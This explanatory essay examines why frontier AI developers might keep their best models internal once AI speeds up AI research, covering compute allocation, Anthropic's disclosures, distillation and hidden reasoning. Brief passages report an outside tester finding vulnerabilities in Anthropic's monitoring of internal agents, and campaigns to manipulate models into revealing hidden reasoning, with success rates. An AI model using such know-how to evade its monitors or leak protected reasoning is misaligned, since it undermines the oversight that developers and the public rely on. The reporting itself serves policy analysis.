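# Why AI developers might keep their best models to themselves once AI speeds up AI research

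## What does it mean to withhold a model?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through chatbot subscriptions and through an API, a paid interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. Both companies also use their models heavily themselves, to write code and analyse experiments, and much of this work goes into building the next model.

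Withholding a model means using it internally while denying general outside access, for any reason. It can last a few weeks or the whole life of the model. Frontier developers routinely withhold models for a short time, since staff work with a new model before customers do. It is unclear whether developers will withhold models for longer, or never release some of them, once AI systems do a large share of AI research. A model may then be worth more to its developer for doing research than as a product.

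### From training to release

Training a large model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Later stages shape its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. The developer saves copies of the model, or snapshots, during training, and staff test them for useful or dangerous abilities.

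Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff or systems use a model for real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internally deployed systems, which already perform tasks and generate value for the company, from tools in development, which are not yet operational. In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), describes provisional internal use of several snapshots of the model during late-stage training.

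More safety testing follows, sometimes with outside testers. The developer may then make a restricted release, giving access only to selected outside organisations, before the general release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the internal phase at weeks or months. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it publicly. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, announced the model on 7 April, and then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

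A developer can stop anywhere along this path. It can delay training, as Anthropic did when it put off pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. It can also abandon a training run, or finish a model and shelve it because it dislikes the test results. A developer withholds a model only when it halts work toward release but keeps using the model internally, so none of these cases counts. The difference matters commercially because the developer loses what it spent on a shelved model but still gets value from a withheld one.

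Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively", because a developer may sell access to a model while also using it to generate training data or maintain core infrastructure, and that internal use is no less sensitive. They prefer to call a model that only its developer can use "unreleased". Under their wider definition, which includes models that are also on sale, a withheld model is one that its developer deploys internally but does not sell access to.

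Even when a company releases a model, it may keep a more powerful version for internal use. Kwon and Casper note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that they can give internal systems permissions no customer gets, such as write access to experimental code or permission to launch training runs.

### The range of access

Release is a matter of degree. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A developer with a model that is useful in research can also sell something derived from the model. For example, it can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

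| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | The model, its outputs and, if it likes, the fact that the model exists |
| Restricted release | Selected organisations use the model on agreed terms | The choice of users and the power to withdraw access |
| Products built on the model | Use it for a fixed purpose, such as scanning software for flaws | The model's other abilities |
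| Weaker or distilled version | Use a model with some of the same abilities | The stronger original |
| General API access | Send any request that the terms allow | The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the power to monitor and refuse |
| Downloadable weights | Run and modify the model on their own hardware | Almost no control |

The first four rows all count as withholding, since the general public cannot send its own requests to the best model. Withholding ends when the developer offers general API access. The developer still has a good deal of control then, under an arrangement that the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this as a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. Once people have downloaded the weights,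 the developer cannot take them back.

A company can fit several rows at once. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them expected developers to train a large base model, keep it to themselves, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Frequent releases are therefore weak evidence that a developer is withholding nothing.

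### Three uses of compute

Compute is processing capacity, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A developer uses it for training runs, for experiments on what to train and how, and for inference, which means running a trained model.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only around 10 percent of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training data that models generate), basic research and other development work. The share for final runs was also low at two smaller Chinese developers, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, though these estimates have wide error bars. Inference cost OpenAI a further $1.8 billion in 2024, according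 to press reports collated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

The proportions may have changed since then, because the totals have grown. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Even with growth on this scale, there is no surplus, and Anthropic has had to look for more compute to keep up with demand for its models.

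AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better ones. It gives developers a new use for inference. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, academics and policy experts. It divides the work into research scientists' tasks, such as choosing hypotheses and interpreting odd results, and research engineers' tasks, such as writing and debugging experiment code. By then, AI systems had helped most with the engineering. One company employee at the workshop was using internal tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train, far more than he could have built himself.

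Once a model can do AI research, a developer can use the same chip-hour to answer a customer's question or to debug a training run. It can also add research labour by running the model it already has on more chips.

A developer needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to run their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that once research is largely automated, a leading developer would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run the AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent for synthetic data. The rest would go to training runs, outside customers and other uses. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, customers compete for chips mainly with the AI researchers' experiments and only to a small extent with the AI researchers themselves.

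### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internal model and its best publicly available one. It can be measured as a lag, which is how far the public model trails in time, or as a capability difference, which is how much better the internal model performs on some test or in some kind of work.

The capability gap between a developer's best model and its public model can grow even if the time lag between them stays the same and the developer never decides to hold anything back. Suppose the developer's best score on some test rises by *r* points a month and the public model trails by *L* months. The public model is then *r* × *L* points behind. With a lag of three months and progress of one point a month, it is three points behind. If automation raises progress to four points a month and the release schedule doesn't change, it is twelve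 points behind. Toner and colleagues expect a similar effect if research accelerates.

Both the lag and the capability difference are hard to measure. The lag depends on when one starts counting, and a developer may have used snapshots well before the model was finished. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could cite only the three weeks that outside evaluators had with the model, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. If a model is never released, the lag lasts until the same developer releases another that matches it. The capability difference varies by field. A model may be far better than the developer's public models at finding software flaws but barely better at writing prose, and outsiders usually cannot make the comparison themselves.

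A wide gap deprives outsiders of the chance to find failures that staff have missed. Users, researchers and journalists test a released model and expose problems, and Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates no such signals. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Rein was an invited tester, so his case shows the value of outside scrutiny, which a developer can in principle allow without a release. A wide gap also leaves governments and security teams less time to respond, because they cannot prepare for progress they cannot see. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but the report warns that one could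 happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside.

### Four reasons for withholding

Developers have four main reasons to withhold a model. The first is research advantage, because the model speeds up its developer's own research and releasing it would give away part of that lead. The second is serving cost. The model may be too expensive to run at a price customers would pay, or the developer may lack the chips to serve them. This can prevent a release even when the model is no use in research. The third is safety, because the developer may fear that outsiders will misuse the model or that it will behave in ways the developer cannot control. The fourth is government pressure, when officials ask or order a developer to limit access.

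The reasons for withholding a model differ in what would have to change before the developer released it. Cheaper inference or more chips would resolve the problem of serving cost, better safeguards would resolve the safety concern, and official consent would resolve the government's objection. None of these changes would remove the motive to keep a research advantage. That motive fades only when rivals have something as good, or when the developer itself has something better.

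Outsiders will find a developer's reasons hard to separate, because a single decision can serve several of them. The interviewee who expected developers to keep their base models gave two motives: "not only because it's uneconomical but also because it risks distillation". Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview for safety, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but the decision also spares chips and leaves rivals without the model.

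A developer that withholds a model for safety may be worried about misuse by outsiders or about the model's own behaviour. Restricting access to vetted staff removes much of the first danger. If the danger is the model's behaviour, internal use is also risky, perhaps more so because of the permissions internal systems can have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate that extended to whether future frontier models should be for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. A developer that withholds a model because of its behaviour but still uses it widely internally should therefore explain that use as well.

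### The argument in four premises

The central argument of this debate concerns research advantage. Stix and colleagues gave a version of it in April 2025. They reasoned that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a frontier developer has, that a developer able to automate this labour could pull away from its competitors, and that it would then have good reason to deny those competitors its best systems. In general form, with the fourth premise as the conclusion, the argument runs:

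1. Models speed up AI research, and the best model speeds it up most.
2. Compute is scarce, so chips that serve customers are not available for research.
3. Outside access to the best model helps rivals.
4. Therefore the best model stays inside longer than it would if it were only a product.

Premise 1 requires the unreleased model to help researchers noticeably more than the model already on sale does. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. That is a company's figure about its own product, and faster individual work does not guarantee faster research. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit the overall pace of research, however quickly the code gets written.

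Premises 2 and 3 each give a developer a reason to withhold a model, even without the other. A developer with more chips than it could use would still have a motive to keep a research tool from its rivals, and a developer with no rivals would still have to choose between using its chips for customers and for experiments. Rivals can use a released model in their own research. Denain and Wu add that followers can train on a frontier model's outputs, study its behaviour for clues to how it was built, or learn from it that something is possible. Withholding the model prevents the last of these only if the developer also keeps quiet about what the model can do.

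The conclusion is that delays will get longer, which could be true even if every model is eventually released. It also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered list, that serving customers takes away more research than their money can fund. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents out some of its data-centre capacity, to Anthropic and Google among others. A developer that sells access can spend the revenue on more computing capacity, so premise 2 favours withholding only where a chip-hour is worth more in research than a customer will pay for it.

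## When is compute worth more for research than for customers?

Serving customers has direct costs, such as electricity and chip rental, and an opportunity cost, which is the value the developer could have gained from the best other use of the same chips. For a frontier developer, that other use is usually research. Anything that makes research chip-hours more productive therefore raises the opportunity cost of serving customers, even if customer demand stays the same.

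### Dividing a fixed supply of chips

Suppose a developer splits a fixed number of chip-hours each month between customers and research. Each additional chip-hour is worth less in either use, because the developer serves its best-paying customers and runs its most promising experiments first. If the last chip-hour given to customers is worth $3 and the last one given to research is worth $5, the developer gains about $2 by moving a chip-hour from customers to research. Each move narrows the difference, and the developer does best when the last chip-hour is worth the same in both uses.

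Calculating how far automation shifts the division of compute requires a formula for value. Suppose a developer has *K* chip-hours and gives *x* to customers and the rest to research. Customers are worth *a* ln(*x*) to the developer and research is worth *b* ln(*K* − *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* and *b* set the importance of each use. With a logarithm, every doubling of compute adds the same value, so the second million chip-hours adds as much as the next two million together. The last chip-hour is then worth *a*/*x* with customers and *b*/(*K* − *x*) in research. Total value is highest when these are equal, at *x* = *aK*/(*a* + *b*), so customers receive the share *a*/(*a* + *b*).

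If *a* and *b* are equal, customers get 50 percent of the compute. If automation then makes *b* four times larger, their share falls to 20 percent. Under this formula, their share never reaches zero, because *a*/*x*, the amount customers would pay for a little more compute, grows without limit as *x* shrinks.

Real customers have budgets, so the first chip-hour sold to them can earn only so much. Writing the customers' value as *a* ln(1 + *x*/*s*) caps that chip-hour's value at *a*/*s*. If *s* is a tenth of *K*, customers get no compute once *b* reaches ten times *a*. The outcome is even more abrupt if returns do not diminish at all, so that every chip-hour sold earns a fixed amount *a* and every research chip-hour earns a fixed amount *b*. The developer then gives all its compute to the more valuable use, even if the difference is a cent.

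| Research value relative to customer value (*b*/*a*) | Customers' share, logarithmic value | Customers' share, capped value | Customers' share, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | Any division is equally good |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 9% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but any prediction that developers will stop serving customers altogether depends on how quickly the returns to research compute diminish, as well as on how useful AI becomes in research. Constant returns seem implausible while people do the research, since a team with twice as many chips does not have twice as many good ideas to test on them. If AI systems also came up with good ideas, that limit would weaken. The research value of each additional chip would then fall more slowly, and the developer would move closer to the all-or-nothing case.

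### When the developer can rent more chips

Treating *K* as fixed is reasonable over a few months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, puts the company's lead time for buying capacity at 12 to 18 months. Over a longer period, a developer can rent more chips, so it can expand research without taking any from customers.

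Suppose the developer can rent any number of chip-hours at a price *p*. It then adds chip-hours to each use until the last one is worth *p*. With logarithmic values, customers get *a*/*p* chip-hours and research gets *b*/*p*. If *b* quadruples, research compute quadruples and customers keep what they had. Their share falls from 50 to 20 percent only because the total has grown, so a falling share doesn't prove that customers are getting less compute.

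Under these conditions, research demand affects customers only by pushing up the price of chips. It may already be doing so. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of a GPU-hour (an hour's use of one AI chip) rose by about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. In the formula, a 30 percent rise in *p* cuts the customers' supply by 23 percent if nothing else changes.

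A developer that runs short of chips can get more at short notice, but at a premium. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told investors that such compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme were the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. As long as short-term capacity is available, the opportunity cost of serving a customer is no higher than the premium price.

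Developers may not always be able to add compute for research without taking it from customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, up from about 400,000 a year earlier. The leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of new chips. If two companies with a combined 20 percent share kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production, and adding more for research would more often leave less for customers.

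Customers can receive more compute even when their share of it falls sharply, if the total grows quickly enough. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives customers 50. If both its compute and the value of research quadruple, customers' share drops to 20 percent, but they receive 80 of the 400 units, 60 percent more than before.

### Higher prices or no sale

Scarce compute is a reason for a developer to charge more and serve fewer people, but not by itself a reason to stop selling. If the last chip-hour in research is worth $12, the developer should turn away a customer who offers $10 and accept one who offers $15, which covers the lost research value and leaves $3. When research becomes more valuable, the developer can raise its price or limit each subscriber's use until the remaining customers are worth serving. Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than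 $10 million over the twelve months to September 2026, as Rijo notes. Such a company could drop most of its small users, keep a few hundred large ones, and still be selling its best model.

Refusing every customer makes sense in narrower circumstances. No customer may be willing to pay as much as the first chip-hour is worth in research, which is the case shown as zero in the table's capped column. Release also has fixed costs, such as safety testing, legal work and support, which a handful of buyers may not cover. A sale can also help rivals, and the price of compute doesn't account for that harm because it depends on who uses the model and what they learn from it.

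Scarce compute alone doesn't explain why a developer would withhold its best model. The formula divides chip-hours between customers and research, but it doesn't determine which model customers get. Suppose the best model uses ten times as much compute per answer as an older one. If customers will pay fifteen times as much for its answers, the developer earns more per chip-hour by selling the best model. If they will pay only five times as much, it earns more by selling the older one, and keeps the best model internal because of the compute needed to serve it. The value of research affects how many chips customers get, but not which model earns more per chip-hour. Even if research were very valuable, a developer could still offer its best model to very few people at a very high price.

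Anthropic's recent prices give little sign that it is driving customers away. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 percent compared with Fable 5. Anthropic attributed both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins. The opportunity cost of serving customers could still be rising, because a task that needs fewer chip-hours can become cheaper while each chip-hour earns as much as before. But a developer with overwhelming research needs would have kept the saved chip-hours for itself, and Anthropic passed at least part of the saving on to customers.

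### How developers divide their compute

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, but Anthropic disclosed its total compute spending and the cost of serving paying customers in its prospectus. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
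| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |

Customers' share fell from 44 to 27 percent, even as spending on them more than doubled. In the logarithmic formula, that corresponds to the value of research rising from about 1.3 to 2.7 times that of customers. This is consistent with automation having doubled the relative value of research in a year, but Anthropic may simply have learned to serve customers with fewer chips, or had more of its investors' money to spend on large training runs.

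Anthropic could apparently have sold more. It told investors it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026 it took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent serving paying customers, yet about two-thirds of its compute went to training, research and internal use. If moving another dollar's worth of compute to customers would have earned another $7, Anthropic must have valued keeping it for research at $7 or more.

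That figure is probably too high. It is an average, and the next customer may pay less than existing ones do. Cloud platforms that resell Claude also take a cut, and a developer cannot easily interrupt a training run to serve customers when demand peaks. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides to divide compute between research and customers. Still, its choices would be hard to explain unless it values using chips for research at well above their cost.

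High research shares predate the automation of AI research. According to Epoch AI, only about 26 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to inference. That is almost the same as Anthropic's share for customers in 2026, though AI did far less of the research in 2024. A shift toward research as automation advances would be evidence for the opportunity-cost argument, and Anthropic's figures for two half-years show one such shift at one company.

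Figures like these measure money, but Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail, wait in queues or stop for debugging. Automation could change this too. An AI system that kept experiments running through the night would make the chips already in the research budget more valuable, which might lead the developer to want more of them or let it manage with fewer.

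### How much AI contributes to research

Anthropic has published the most about its own use of AI. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Staff also use Claude to run experiments, produce training data and automate safety audits. However, the amount of code is a poor measure of research. Researchers who can have a program written in minutes will ask for many that would not have been worth a day's work, so 45 times as much code may produce only a few times as many useful results.

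Anthropic also valued its internal use of Claude at the rates it charges customers. In April 2026, monthly usage by its staff and systems was worth more than its monthly spending on personnel, excluding stock compensation, for the first time. The value of that usage rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

List prices greatly overstate what this usage cost Anthropic, which kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of the year. But list prices may be a fair measure of opportunity cost. If customers were waiting to buy the same capacity at those prices, Anthropic gave up sales worth more than its cash payroll to use Claude itself. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues likewise valued $100,000 of compute as much as $1,000,000 of salary. The comparison is weaker if Anthropic could not have sold all that capacity at full price,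 and 250 times as much usage would be hard to sell in any market.

Other measures describe the kind of work AI does. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still required human intervention, according to Help Net Security. Such a system saves researchers' time, but OpenAI has not shown how much sooner its next model arrives as a result.

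The pace of progress is the better test, but Anthropic's own statements about it differ. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures that apply at each level of capability, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November, in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current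 models.

As Zinner notes, these statements are compatible, since the system card covers one model and the later filing covers where the company expects its research to go. The system card is the better evidence on whether to withhold a model that exists now, and it doesn't support the claim that the model has doubled the pace of research. The later filing matters for decisions about the next models, because a company deciding how to divide next year's chips will go by what it expects research to be worth then.

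An independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to an Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and its headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Those increases could well have sped up progress without any help from Claude.

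Anthropic nonetheless plans as if AI's contribution will become very large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves its own successors, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic told investors it believes that the compute it uses internally "compounds these gains", because each version of Claude helps to build the next. In the formula, compounding makes *b* larger, since a chip-hour that speeds up later research is worth more than the first result it produces. However, the prospectus is meant to attract investors, and Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about AI that fully designs its own successor.

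### When experiments are the bottleneck

The opportunity-cost argument depends on automation making research compute more valuable. Many people doubt that the increase will be large, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and faster thinking does not shorten the wait. Suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and coding, and the other half to running experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent of the original time, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

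Ege Erdil made this objection in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published soon after GPT-5's launch. Erdil is a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training data for automating software engineering. He said automating the research effort is useful, but "by itself, it's not going to drive this enormous capabilities progress". He also thought models were very far from doing fairly simple software engineering on their own. Models have since become much better at this, but his point about compute doesn't depend on how well they do it.

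Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, thinks AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster. He expects a company with automated researchers to run thousands or millions of copies of them. But he told Transformer that limited compute was the strongest objection to a rapid explosion driven by software alone. He replies that capable AI could learn more from each chip, for example by designing better training curricula, streamlining experiments or compressing models without losing much performance. In the example above, this would also shorten the half of the project that runs on the chips.

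Whether the bottleneck weakens the case for keeping compute inside depends on what was scarce beforehand. Suppose each experiment takes 10 hours of a researcher's time and 100 chip-hours, and the staff have 1,000 working hours a week. They can run 100 experiments, using 10,000 chip-hours. If the developer has 50,000 chip-hours, research can't use the other 40,000, so the developer may as well sell them. Now suppose AI cuts the researcher's time to one hour per experiment. The staff could run 1,000 experiments, but that would take 100,000 chip-hours, twice what the developer has. Chips are now the bottleneck, and every 100 chip-hours sold to customers mean one fewer experiment.

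In this case, even if Erdil is right that progress will not explode, the opportunity cost of serving customers would still have risen from zero to a substantial level. But if the staff had started with more experiments planned than the chips could run, the chips would still have limited how many they ran. AI would then have made a research chip-hour more valuable only by choosing better experiments or running them more efficiently. OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that frontier developers were closer to this second case, since they already used most of their chips for research. Automated coding alone would then shift the division of chips between research and customers less than a fourfold rise in *b* implies. Better judgement about which experiments to run could shift it much more.

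Data may be a bottleneck too. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the need for real-world data will slow AI down, because a model can reason well from wrong assumptions and still make no progress. Erdil agrees. Davidson doubts that this holds for AI research, because the developers who build the models also produce the most relevant data, which are examples of people doing AI research. If Narayanan and Erdil are right, part of what a developer needs to learn comes from use outside the company. Some of the compute that serves customers would then also help research, and moving chips away from customers would slow research in a way the formula leaves out.

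### Research or the rest of the economy

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the whole economy rather than from automating research. This is a claim about *a* in the formula. A model that can do much of an AI researcher's job can probably do a lot of other skilled work, and customers will pay for that. If *a* and *b* both quadruple, the division of compute stays the same, but if *a* grows faster than *b*, customers should get a larger share.

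Anthropic's accounts show how quickly *a* can grow. Its revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, while its spending on serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about six times as much revenue as a year earlier. A measure of automation inside Anthropic would not capture this growth. Over the same period, however, the share of compute that went to customers fell. If the company was dividing its chips sensibly, its estimate of research's value must have grown even faster than *a*.

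Unlike Erdil and Barnett, Stix and colleagues expect that revenue from selling access may quickly look small beside what a company could gain by using its most advanced systems itself, especially if it aims to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people. One argument for this view is that a developer collects only part of the value its AI creates for the economy. Suppose a model saves a firm $100 of work and costs $10 to run. If several developers offer equally good models, competition pushes the price toward $10, and the firm keeps most of the benefit. It is harder for competitors to erode a research lead. A developer can also use a new model for its own research immediately, whereas most customers have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it.

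So far competition has not pushed prices that low, since Anthropic had 85 percent of its revenue left after serving costs. Scarce compute may explain this, because a developer has little reason to cut prices when customers want more than it can supply. The margin could shrink once new data centres open, and Anthropic warns investors that its margins may narrow as hardware arrives before the revenue it will support. Lower margins would reduce *a* and push compute toward research, the reverse of what Erdil and Barnett's argument implies.

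Their argument is stronger over a longer period. Research is worth so much to a company mainly because it leads to models that the company can later sell or use profitably. If the rest of the economy will pay enormous sums for automation, a better model is also worth more when it arrives, and *b* rises along with *a*. A developer that expects this has a reason to favour research for a while and a strong reason to sell afterwards. It gives up sales today, and the compute that revenue could buy, for larger sales later. How much of that later revenue it collects depends on whether a rival develops a comparable model first.

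## What does a developer gain by keeping a model from rivals?

A developer that gives up sales to do research is betting that it will reach the next valuable model before its rivals do. Keeping its current model from them may improve its chances. Once a model is on sale, rivals can use it in their own research, train on its outputs or study it to learn what is possible. Its release may also push them to work harder.

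### Rivals as customers

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access because OpenAI staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI had good coding models of its own, so its staff presumably found Claude better for some of the work. The episode doesn't show how much Claude helped them, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same month, too soon for the loss of Claude to make much difference.

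How much a developer gains by withholding a model depends on what its rivals would use instead. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of its developer's research, while the best model available elsewhere lets rivals work at 1.5 times the unaided pace. In a year, the developer does 24 months' worth of unaided research and its rivals do 18. With access to the new model, the rivals would also have done 24, so withholding it gives the developer a lead of six months' worth of research. If the rivals' substitute makes them 1.9 times as fast, the lead is only about one month's worth.

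A rival that rents a model gets more research labour, but it also needs chips to run the experiments that this labour designs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a rival with few chips gains little from a better AI researcher. A developer protecting its research lead should therefore worry most about customers with as much compute as the developer itself.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Rivals with less compute have more to gain from distillation, because another developer has already paid for the expensive training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can make compute several times as effective. If distillation tripled the efficiency of a developer with 10% of the leader's compute, that developer could train as if it had 30%.

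The gain varies by skill, because distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) copies some skills better than others. The Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3 percent and the smallest of these models scored 83.9 percent. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the same small model scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from could keep the same broad abilities. A rival also has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings. But distillation requires only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

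US developers have repeatedly accused competitors of doing this without permission. OpenAI claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic later accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In July, Moonshot had denied using distillation to create its Kimi K3 model.

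Outsiders can't easily check these accusations, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. The evidence against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is firmer because Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that it had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* notes that this broke terms of service similar to xAI's.

Developers can make distillation less useful to rivals by hiding part of what the model produces. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI shows users a summary of these steps and hides the full text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal test of this protection, in which OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a stronger model's outputs. Some copies were trained only on what users normally see, which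 is final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. Others also received the exact reasoning. The second group generally did better on cybersecurity tests and kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The study measured what the hidden text adds, so it doesn't show that rivals learn little from the visible outputs.

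OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts in July 2026 to manipulate its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over the two busiest days, but did not say how often the attempts worked. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign. In OpenAI's later tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, and 0.2 percent of the time against the better-protected GPT-6.2 Astra. Methods that OpenAI didn't test may work better, but a developer that can protect its models' reasoning this well has less need to withhold the whole model.

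### Learning what is possible

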